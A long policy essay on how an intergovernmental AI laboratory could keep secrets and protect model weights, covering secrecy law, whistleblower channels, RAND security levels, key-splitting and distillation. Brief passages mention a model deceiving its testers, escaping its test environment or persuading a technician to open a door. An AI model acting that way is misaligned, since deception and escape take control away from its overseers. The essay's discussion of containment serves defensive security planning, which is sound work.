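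The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that such knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. Outsiders also had trouble judging how serious the weaknesses were. On 2 December, three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

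A shared laboratory that made the same discovery would face a harder choice. Under Euratom's rule, it would have to inform all the member states at once. Each would want to protect its own networks, but its intelligence services could also use the weakness to read other countries' messages, including fellow members'. If the laboratory told only some governments, the rest would have paid for research that left them exposed. The treaty could require the laboratory to keep the method in-house and to tell every member's cyber-defence agency at the same time which systems to replace and by what date. The companies' announcement shows that such a warning is possible, though governments that do not know the method have to trust that the warning is urgent.

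### Free speech

The main American court case on born-secret information ended without a final ruling. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and pieced the design together from published material and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive* a federal judge blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict speech for a time.

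While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court decided whether the state may ban people from publishing what they have worked out for themselves. By suing, the government had confirmed that Morland's account was largely right.

A ban on publishing AI methods would be harder to defend than a ban on publishing hydrogen bomb designs, because a better training method can improve medical software as well as weapons. American appeals courts have also held that the constitution protects source code as speech. A treaty like MIRI's, which forbids everyone from publishing such methods, would therefore face a serious challenge in the United States. A law limited to people who accepted the laboratory's secrecy rules would be much safer, because American courts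 have long allowed the government to hold its employees to such promises. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict speech to protect information received in confidence, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Journalists are difficult to cover because a leaked method is just as useful to a thief who reads it in a newspaper, but threatening reporters with prison would also protect the laboratory from embarrassment. The treaty could exempt people who only receive and publish information, unless they publish weights or detailed instructions knowing that doing so would put lives at risk.

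### Independent discovery

Secrecy cannot prevent other people from having the same idea. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Trade-secret law lets anyone use a method they worked out themselves, and a law against leaks from a competing laboratory should do the same.

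Some leaks are very hard to prove. If a researcher leaves for a rival that announces a similar method six months later, the rival may have stolen the idea or may have already been working on it for a year. Companies could protect themselves by keeping dated research notes, or by lodging a digital fingerprint of the notes with a third party, which proves the notes existed by that date without revealing their contents. A company with no notes from before the new recruit arrived would have to explain how it came up with the method.

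Even knowledge carried in someone's memory can look like independent work. The centrifuge that Urenco developed owed much to Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had built such machines as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. The Soviets let him leave in 1956 without his papers, and he reconstructed the design from memory at the University of Virginia. Still, temporary secrecy can be worthwhile. The two AI companies need it only until the weak encryption is replaced, and a shared laboratory may need it only until it has made a new method safe.

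### Hidden dangers and whistleblowers

Secrecy can also hide safety problems. If a laboratory's model deceived its testers, or its managers skipped a test to meet a deadline, the law against leaks would bind everyone who knew. The danger is greater in an exclusive laboratory, because no outside company would be building similar models in which it might notice the same fault.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also have an anonymous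 reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks, so a hardware engineer who came across evidence might not qualify. It also does not protect people who go straight to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, does allow public disclosure when there is an imminent danger. But the directive does not affect national rules on classified information, so its strongest protection may not apply to a laboratory's most dangerous secrets. Neither law would automatically bind an international organisation, so the treaty would need its own exception.

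That exception must hold in every member state. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the company's illegal agreements with its customers. The Commission fined Roche, but Switzerland arrested Adams and convicted him of economic espionage. His wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the EU's court ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses, because it had carelessly let Roche identify him. A researcher at a shared laboratory could face the same thing if one member state welcomed their warning and another charged them with leaking.

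The treaty could let any employee take classified evidence to an inspector who reports to the member states and not to the director. Nobody could prosecute an employee for reporting an honest concern this way, even if it turned out to be mistaken. If the inspector did not respond within a fixed time, the employee could go to a committee of cleared legislators from the member countries. Security officials will worry that each new recipient is another possible source of leaks, which is a reason to keep the committee small.

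It is harder to decide what should happen if the committee also does nothing. A complete ban on going public would depend on governments acting against a laboratory they had paid for and might be relying on for military strength, while a general right to publish would give every disgruntled employee a defence. The exception could cover revealing the danger but not the method. A researcher could then disclose that a model had escaped its test environment, but not how to train one that would. Courts would still have to decide some borderline cases.

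Such a channel would also help the laboratory keep its secrets. FDO dismissed Veerman some time after he reported a colleague who had centrifuge drawings at home. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that Veerman had lost his job because of his warnings.

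## Setting security rules stricter than those of nuclear and biological laboratories

A law against leaks deters only people whom a court can punish, which mostly excludes foreign intelligence services. The laboratory would therefore also need walls, locks and carefully designed computers. Several proposals call for protection similar to or stricter than what governments give nuclear weapons and deadly germs.

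### What the proposals demand

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be "one of the most secure facilities on Earth", perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Like nuclear weapons systems, it would use specialised hardware with no internet connection. They also list biometric locks, cameras, patrols, "lifestyle monitoring" of scientists, and compartmentalisation (giving each person only the secret information their work requires). Many secret laboratories already do these things. They do not specify which attackers the measures must stop, so nobody could check whether MAGIC met their standard.

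Some of the examples Hausenloy and colleagues use are weak. They cite the Manhattan Project to show that a large project can stay secret, although Klaus Fuchs was passing its bomb design to the Soviet Union. They also say that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors scientists' finances and psychological fitness. The agency publishes guidance on insider threats, but national authorities and the facilities do the monitoring.

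GUARD, the laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, would have a similar monopoly, so a thief would gain about as much by breaking in. CIGI's framework convention would confine very risky AI work to a joint laboratory, much as governments confine work on Ebola to sealed rooms. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore take biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories as a precedent for operating procedures and decision-making. That precedent covers how to run the laboratory safely, but not how well it must resist spies.

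Forethought's draft treaty has the strictest wording. It counts models as secure only if nobody can steal them "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks" or realistically turn them into unsafe models. The draft does not list measures that would achieve this.

### How nuclear and germ laboratories work

The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection rest on the idea that guards must reach a thief before the thief gets away. Sensors detect an intruder, walls and locks slow the intruder, and an armed force responds. Larger amounts of material need stricter protection, and two kilograms of plutonium are enough for the top category. Operators should keep top-category material in an inner area and watch everyone who enters, for example with the two-person rule, under which two colleagues observe each other. The recommendations become binding only when states write them into law. IAEA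 inspectors check the accounts of nuclear material, mainly to catch governments diverting it to weapons, but IAEA experts review a site's fences and guards only by invitation.

The US Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-grade material. They undergo background checks before hiring, and every year a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and a security official each review them. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. Supervisors can remove someone from sensitive work immediately if they see worrying behaviour. The rules also exclude anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years.

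The US Select Agent rules require laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins to register and accept inspections, which can come without notice. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Laboratories must keep an inventory of stored samples and report any theft or loss immediately. For the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola and anthrax, they must also monitor whether staff remain suitable and put at least three physical barriers in front of the samples.

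BSL-4 rules are mostly about keeping germs in. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets, and filters clean the air before it leaves. The labs also need protection from thieves. Banker & Tradesman's *In Age of Terror Threats, BSL-4 Safety Begins With Lab Design* describes key cards, eye scans, guards and cameras, with full access only for staff who have full security clearance.

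These systems have sometimes failed badly. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the laboratory's most trusted employees. An AI laboratory that only copied these rules could fail in the same ways.

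### Why the comparison holds only in part

If someone takes five kilograms of plutonium from a vault, the vault holds five kilograms less, and a careful count can reveal the theft. Counts are imperfect. The US government's records for 1944 to 2009 show 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than it could find, a gap it attributes largely to measurement and accounting errors. But copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a count cannot reveal the theft.

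Germs fall between nuclear material and an AI laboratory's secrets in how easily a theft can be detected. A researcher can remove an invisible quantity and grow more, so every vial may still be in the freezer after a theft. Inventories can also be badly wrong. In 2009 Fort Detrick found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database.

An AI laboratory would instead have to record every time someone reads the weights and limit how fast data can leave. A speed limit delays a thief, as a thick wall does. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. The slower line could still carry about 20,000 words a second, far more than 3,000 people could read. But AI agents doing research might well need more, and experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed sharply about whether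 such limits would work without hurting legitimate use.

Speed limits are also little use against the theft of an algorithmic insight, which may fit on one page.

Biological laboratories are a better precedent than nuclear ones in one respect, because they are designed on the assumption that a virus will spread if it can. An AI model might also try to escape without a thief's help, so an AI laboratory has to guard against the model as well as against intruders. Containing a model might be harder than containing a virus, because a virus cannot write software or persuade a technician to open a door.

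| Measure | Purpose | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nested secure areas | Keep unauthorised people away from the material | Shielded rooms and an isolated network for the weights |
| Two-person rule | Stop one person from acting alone | Two approvals for any operation on the weights |
| Repeated reliability checks | Notice when a trusted person becomes a risk | Regular reviews of everyone who can reach the weights |
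| Inventory | Notice a theft or loss | A register of copies and a log of every access |
| Physical delay | Give guards time to respond | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Air filters and sealed suits | Keep germs from escaping | Test environments from which a model cannot reach other systems |
| Outside inspection | Find faults that staff miss or hide | Inspectors who answer to the member states |

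Outside inspection would take the most work to arrange. Another RAND report describes four ways to enforce AI security standards: binding government rules, government approval of companies that want federal contracts, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help. All four assume a company that deals with one national government. An intergovernmental laboratory would need inspectors appointed by its members, who could check the locks and access logs without seeing the weights. The World Health Organization similarly inspects the two laboratories that officially hold the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, every two years.

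### RAND's five Security Levels

Founders can use RAND's report to specify more precisely how secure a laboratory must be. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to military takeover, and defines five Security Levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND based them on interviews with about 30 specialists from governments, AI companies and the security industry. The table gives rough costs for one operation, as Juijn and colleagues summarise them.

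| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Cost of their operation | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Encryption, access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | $10,000 | Guarded data centres, weights kept on servers only, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; sweeps for hidden devices |
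| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Hardware limits on output, chips that keep weights encrypted in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, they would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time and all eight 0.4 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one corrupt administrator had the passwords to all eight, they would give little more protection than a single layer.

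RAND defines SL5 as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. Forethought's draft treaty goes further and requires that such attacks never succeed. RAND judged in 2024 that even SL5 was not yet possible.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said that a company could not protect its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. If a founding treaty simply demanded "SL5", its members could therefore still disagree about much of what that required.

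### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, published a first draft of detailed security rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

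The most important weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and digitally signed software could run there. Critical operations on the weights would need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of each enclave, and larger transfers would go on encrypted drives. Researchers and AI agents could run experiments more freely on the wider isolated network.

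Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement might prevent the laboratory from training one model across several sites. CERN for AI, with up to five campuses, could perhaps accept that limit. Juijn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that one campus could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing, but companies have since built much bigger clusters.

The rules for people could be a greater burden. Anyone using even the wider network would have to work in a "Red Zone", a shielded area without wireless devices and normally without windows. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels could be there without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. If 1,000 researchers used the network every day, the laboratory would have to put most of them through its strictest check or employ many escorts. Grading the checks by access spares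 most staff the strictest one, but it would not help these researchers much. The network could at least include offices in large cities, so researchers would not have to live next to a data centre.

An intergovernmental laboratory would have a security advantage over companies because it could ask its member states' national security agencies for help directly. RAND expects that some measures will need such help, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's findings in arguing that security may be beyond private companies.

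The agencies that help protect the laboratory would learn where its defences are weak. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations on its soil. Each member of a shared laboratory is foreign to the others, and one of them has to host it. Forethought itself says that involving more actors is a security disadvantage of an international project.

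Hardware raises a similar problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could let China sabotage an American project's data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A laboratory founded to reduce dependence on the United States would face this risk from the United States instead, because it would probably have to buy chips designed by American companies.

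### Where the companies stand in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at the leading companies falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches it. In 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined attack by a leading state. Google DeepMind's published plan at the time was to use only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

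Anthropic had gone further by then. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protection for its strongest model, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. Its policy did not claim to stop states that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI found a hidden device in September 2026, so it evidently searches its rooms for them, as RAND recommends for SL3 data centres.

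Standards are still taking shape even for the middle levels. The agenda for a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. In July the institute published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers threats to such centres and gaps in their protection, and asked for comments by late September. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with the companies. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not commit their employers to following it.

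Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting a research laboratory. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that builders could use proven technology today to secure centres that only run models, if they accept fixed software, limited connections and few visitors. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, compare such a centre to a factory and see little promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Researchers change their software every day, so they could not work in a centre where it is fixed. A shared laboratory could still use one to run a finished model for its members while training the next at a more flexible, less secure site.

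### Two tiers against state attackers

CERN for AI has the clearest security plan among the proposals for competing laboratories. Juijn and colleagues would protect most research at SL1 or SL2, so that universities and companies could take part easily. The sensitive part, protected at SL3 or SL4, would include models above a certain level of risk, some defensive technology, and a unit that collects warnings about dangerous AI. Governments that wanted the sensitive results would have to prove that their own systems were secure. Juijn and colleagues would consider SL5 or a third tier later.

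The laboratory's planners expect a project costing billions to face attacks up to the level that SL4 is meant to stop. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each carry out more than a hundred operations a year at that level. Yet the planners make SL3 the immediate priority for the weights and algorithmic insights, and only the rules for staff would start at SL4. The weights and insights would therefore start with weaker protection than the planners think they need.

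A leading state might also make stealing from the laboratory a top priority. A $1 billion operation would cost about 3 per cent of the laboratory's €31.5 billion budget (counting a dollar as a euro) and could obtain the main product of that spending. A state that already has better models would have little reason to pay so much. The danger would grow as the laboratory caught up, but the laboratory cannot wait until then to start building for SL5. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 centres in the United States to cost tens of billions of dollars, which could be as much as the whole CERN for AI budget.

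The boundary between the tiers also needs to be clearer. Juijn and colleagues suggest interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, as an example of open work. But some of this research needs direct access to the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues would put it inside the Weight Enclaves. CERN for AI could keep such work open when it uses small or old models and move it to the upper tier when it uses the newest ones.

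A model's risk may become clear only after training, when testers find out what it can do. If the laboratory trained the model at SL2 and moved it up afterwards, a thief might already have a copy, particularly since SL2 does not cover insiders. The laboratory should therefore train every large model in the upper tier and move it down only if testing shows it is harmless. This would put more staff under strict rules than the plan suggests, but it is justified because the laboratory could never get a stolen copy back.

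### Dividing the weights among nine founders

Most of these measures protect the laboratory from outsiders and individual insiders, but Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights is meant to stop one of the founders, chiefly the United States, from taking the model for itself. Two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. The plan's summary includes this requirement, but the draft treaty omits it.

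The laboratory could encrypt the whole file and divide the key, a random number that fits on one line, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Cutting the file itself into nine pieces would work poorly, because losing one piece would damage the model. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, two people who each know one point on the line can work out the key together, but neither can do so alone. A suitable curve (a polynomial of degree five) takes six points to determine. If the key is the height at which this curve crosses the axis and each founder gets one point on it, any six founders could recover the key, while five together would learn nothing about it.

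The method would handle trouble with three founders fairly well:

| What happens to three founders | Can the others still unlock the weights? | Can an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| They refuse to take part | Yes, but only if all six agree | No |
| They lose their points | Yes, but only if all six agree | No |
| A thief copies their points | Yes | Only with three more points |
| They secretly help an attacker | Yes, but only if all six agree | Only with three more points |

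If three founders refused, any one of the other six could lock everyone out by refusing too. If a thief copied three points and the founders noticed, they could make the stolen points useless by creating a new set for the same key and destroying the old ones.

If each founder independently has a 20 per cent chance of losing its point to a thief, the thief has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting at least six points. But if each founder also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, there is about a 9 per cent chance that four or more refuse and nobody can use the model. Requiring more founders to agree would lower the risk of a successful theft but raise the risk that the model cannot be used.

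The founders' risks would not be independent. Five of them belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and share a great deal of secret information, and they would need only one more point. All nine might buy the same equipment to store their points, so a single fault could expose every point. The United States could also press five of the other eight founders, all of which are its military allies, to agree.

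The lock would not match Forethought's voting rules either. The United States would have enough votes to block the release or deployment of any model, yet six other founders could unlock the weights without it. Requiring the United States to take part in every unlocking would fix the mismatch, but would also let it prevent everyone else from using the weights.

A more basic problem is that chips need the weights in readable form to use them, so the lock mainly protects a stored copy. Training changes the weights constantly, and large runs often break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers restart from a saved copy each time. If every restart required fresh approval, six governments would have to agree about eight times a day. They would probably approve a whole run in advance,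 which would leave the lock open for months.

Confidential computing could help by decrypting the weights inside the chips and keeping them hidden from whoever operates the data centre. The founders could also approve only certain software on certain chips. But in 2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for real use, and Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will resist direct attacks on the hardware. This matters because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which could seize the buildings and chips.

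For that case, Forethought wants kill switches in every data centre, with access for the leaders of all the founding countries. It does not say whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, and each leader had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or under pressure, the chance of a false shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year. Requiring two or three leaders would reduce that risk and still allow a quick response. The number should be much lower than the six who unlock the weights, because engineers can reverse a shutdown but not the release of a model.

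### Learning from a model's outputs

A rival may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it learns to respond similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can do the same with a model it doesn't own, as long as it can ask it questions. The copy is usually worse than the original, and the rival still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

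Distillation can be cheap. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 teaching a small Meta model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many questions each user can ask. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach. A per-account limit would therefore have stopped little of this unless the company also checked who was behind the accounts and looked for similar questions across them. A laboratory could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training, but this would make the answers harder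 for honest users to check.

Distillation is a particular problem for a shared laboratory because its members pay for access. Forethought would sell restricted access even to non-members in good standing, and CERN for AI would let companies build products on its closed models, so neither laboratory could withhold its models entirely. Either could give the public a smaller model and run the strongest one in a secure centre for a few approved government users. Companies in the member states would then get only the weaker model, although their taxes had helped pay for the better one. A member government could still save the answers its officials received and use them to train its own model.

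## Controlling what staff share, publish and take with them

A researcher can give away a training method in one conversation, whereas copying a model by distillation takes thousands of questions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods are harder to guard than weights. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training recipe may exist as code, in a design document, on a whiteboard and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Experts told RAND that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

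Outsiders can work out some insights from a finished product. Once a company releases a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works and can avoid testing many others. The release doesn't reveal a subtle trick for keeping training stable. Using stolen methods also takes more resources than using stolen weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to train a model. A thief who lacks these can still sell the methods to someone who has them.

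### RAND's levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They list 44 ways to steal insights. RAND's earlier study of model weights covered 38 of these. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher into a seemingly innocent conversation, and learning from former employees. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees.

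The study defines five levels of protection for insights, designed against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A laboratory could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it expected thieves to go after the weights. To illustrate the levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret recipe depends on the data mix.

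| Level | How she gets her answer | Some other rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | The other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | Compartments with codenames and separate secrecy agreements, no personal devices, spot checks |
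| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked | Review of publications, approval for foreign travel, reports on relationships, searches on leaving |
| 5 | She does not know who works on the recipe, so an office passes on her request and staff hand over the answer on a drive | No remote work, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels are close to normal industry practice. Level 3 begins to slow people down, though defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works, and a company might need government help to reach them.

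RAND's experts mostly accepted that the strictest measures met a security need and would have substantial drawbacks, but they disagreed sharply about whether the measures were worth it. The study does not estimate how much productivity would be lost. Only one of the 20 experts had AI research listed as an area of expertise, so the study's account of how the rules would affect research comes mainly from security specialists.

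Level 5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared under a single national system, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. An intergovernmental laboratory could not follow that rule and still share its best methods among its members. The study allows an equivalent check in place of a national clearance, and a common vetting office might provide one. But each member would have to trust that office with secrets that countries normally reserve for their own citizens.

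### An open floor or compartments

If staff can ask any colleague about their work, one insider can learn almost everything. Companies have begun to limit this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been let into the project.

Suppose a laboratory divides 300 researchers and their secrets equally among three compartments. An insider can then leak about a third of what the laboratory knows, and about 67 per cent of pairs of researchers cannot compare notes because they are in different compartments. With ten compartments, an insider can leak only about a tenth, but about 90 per cent of pairs cannot compare notes. Adding compartments therefore reduces leaks but also useful conversations, unless the boundaries separate people who rarely need to talk.

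Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating the design of networks from the processing of training data. That looks disruptive, because each team's choices affect the other's, as their story of the data researcher illustrates. Separating the people who train models from those who make finished models run cheaply would probably interrupt fewer conversations.

An AI assistant with access to all of a laboratory's code may also suggest one team's secret method to someone on another team, without anyone intending it. The laboratory would have to give each assistant only the access its user has. At level 4, developers working on sensitive insights could not use assistants hosted by outside companies. A new laboratory without a leading model of its own would then lose the best assistants available for its research.

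### What happened at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves wanted everyone in the Manhattan Project to know what their own job required and nothing else. He later wrote that this improved efficiency as well as security, because it made people "stick to their knitting". Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, disagreed. He held a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division heard about the bomb's main problems. Groves disliked it but let it continue. AI Frontiers describes a town where people could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, a description that fits the machinists and clerks better than the senior scientists.

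The evidence on speed favours Oppenheimer, but much of it is anecdotal. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group of young army technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they completed nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman thought they found better methods because they understood the work. But he told this story decades later, and during the faster period the group also had more experience and had learned to run several problems at once.

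Compartmentalizing information also created a danger at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Workers there did not know enough about the material to see that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and Feynman went to explain the physics to the workers.

The colloquia's value to Soviet spies is harder to judge. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, both worked on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, so each could have described much of it from his own work. David Greenglass, a machinist, was not in the group that attended the colloquia, but he passed on sketches of parts he had helped to make. Compartments might still have limited what Fuchs knew about the rest of the bomb. When he worked on uranium enrichment in New York earlier in 1944, he told his courier that one group did not know what another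 was doing, whereas at Los Alamos he could report on the whole design.

Oppenheimer's open discussions took place behind a fence, in a remote town where censors read the mail. His scientists also had no better-paying rival to join. A laboratory in London or Paris could copy the discussions but not the isolation. It could limit open discussions to the few hundred people who train its largest models. That would preserve most of the useful conversations, but one spy in the group could still steal a great deal.

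### What to publish

CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An AI laboratory with the same rule would appeal to academics and would not need an office to decide what to keep secret. But it would also give every advance it made in training to its competitors or, if it were the only laboratory allowed to develop frontier AI, to anyone willing to break the ban.

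A laboratory could instead review each paper before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Researchers under an embargo at least know roughly when they can publish, whereas an open-ended review may leave them waiting while someone outside publishes the same idea. A shared laboratory could limit each review to, say, 30 days and require written reasons for every refusal.

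Another option is to publish safety research and keep the rest secret. Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2023, when it said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. But the same discovery can make models both safer and more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Developers later used the method to turn language models into useful chatbots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had obtained the core techniques before publication could have used them to improve every later model. A laboratory that published all its safety work would have given away one of the most valuable methods in the field.

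### Evidence that could help competitors

Safety evidence can also reveal how a company does its research. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers".

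Two weeks earlier, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed whether the company's models might act against its wishes. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but only suggested minor edits. The review relied only on an internal risk report, so it contained less that Anthropic might want to hide. Even so, the contrast suggests that a company can often publish how its models behave, but has more reason to hide what makes its research faster.

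The terms on which METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report are a useful model for a shared laboratory. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was free to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Member states could give their own inspectors the full evidence and publish a version like METR's, so that the public would know which conclusions it had to take partly on trust.

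### Notice, paid leave and non-compete clauses

A researcher who resigns still knows what they learned at the laboratory, even if it ends their access at once, so the laboratory can try to delay their next job. A notice period keeps them on the staff for weeks or months. On garden leave, they are paid but do no work and get no new information. A non-compete clause restricts where they can work after they leave, and they are sometimes unpaid while it applies.

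The law on non-compete clauses varies widely:

| Place | Rule |
|---|---|
| California | Void for ordinary employees, even if they signed the clause in another state |
| Florida | Up to four years for some well-paid staff, under a 2025 law |
| Germany | Up to two years, if the employer pays at least half of the former pay |
| France | Valid only if limited in scope and if the employer pays compensation |
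| England | Valid if no wider than the employer reasonably needs |

An intergovernmental laboratory would write its own staff rules but would depend on national courts to enforce them against people who had left. Many rival employers are in California, where the courts would be unlikely to help. EU officials already face a milder restriction. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about any new job, and it can forbid work that is related to their last three years of service and conflicts with its interests. A Joint Undertaking under the EU's staff rules would have this power from the start.

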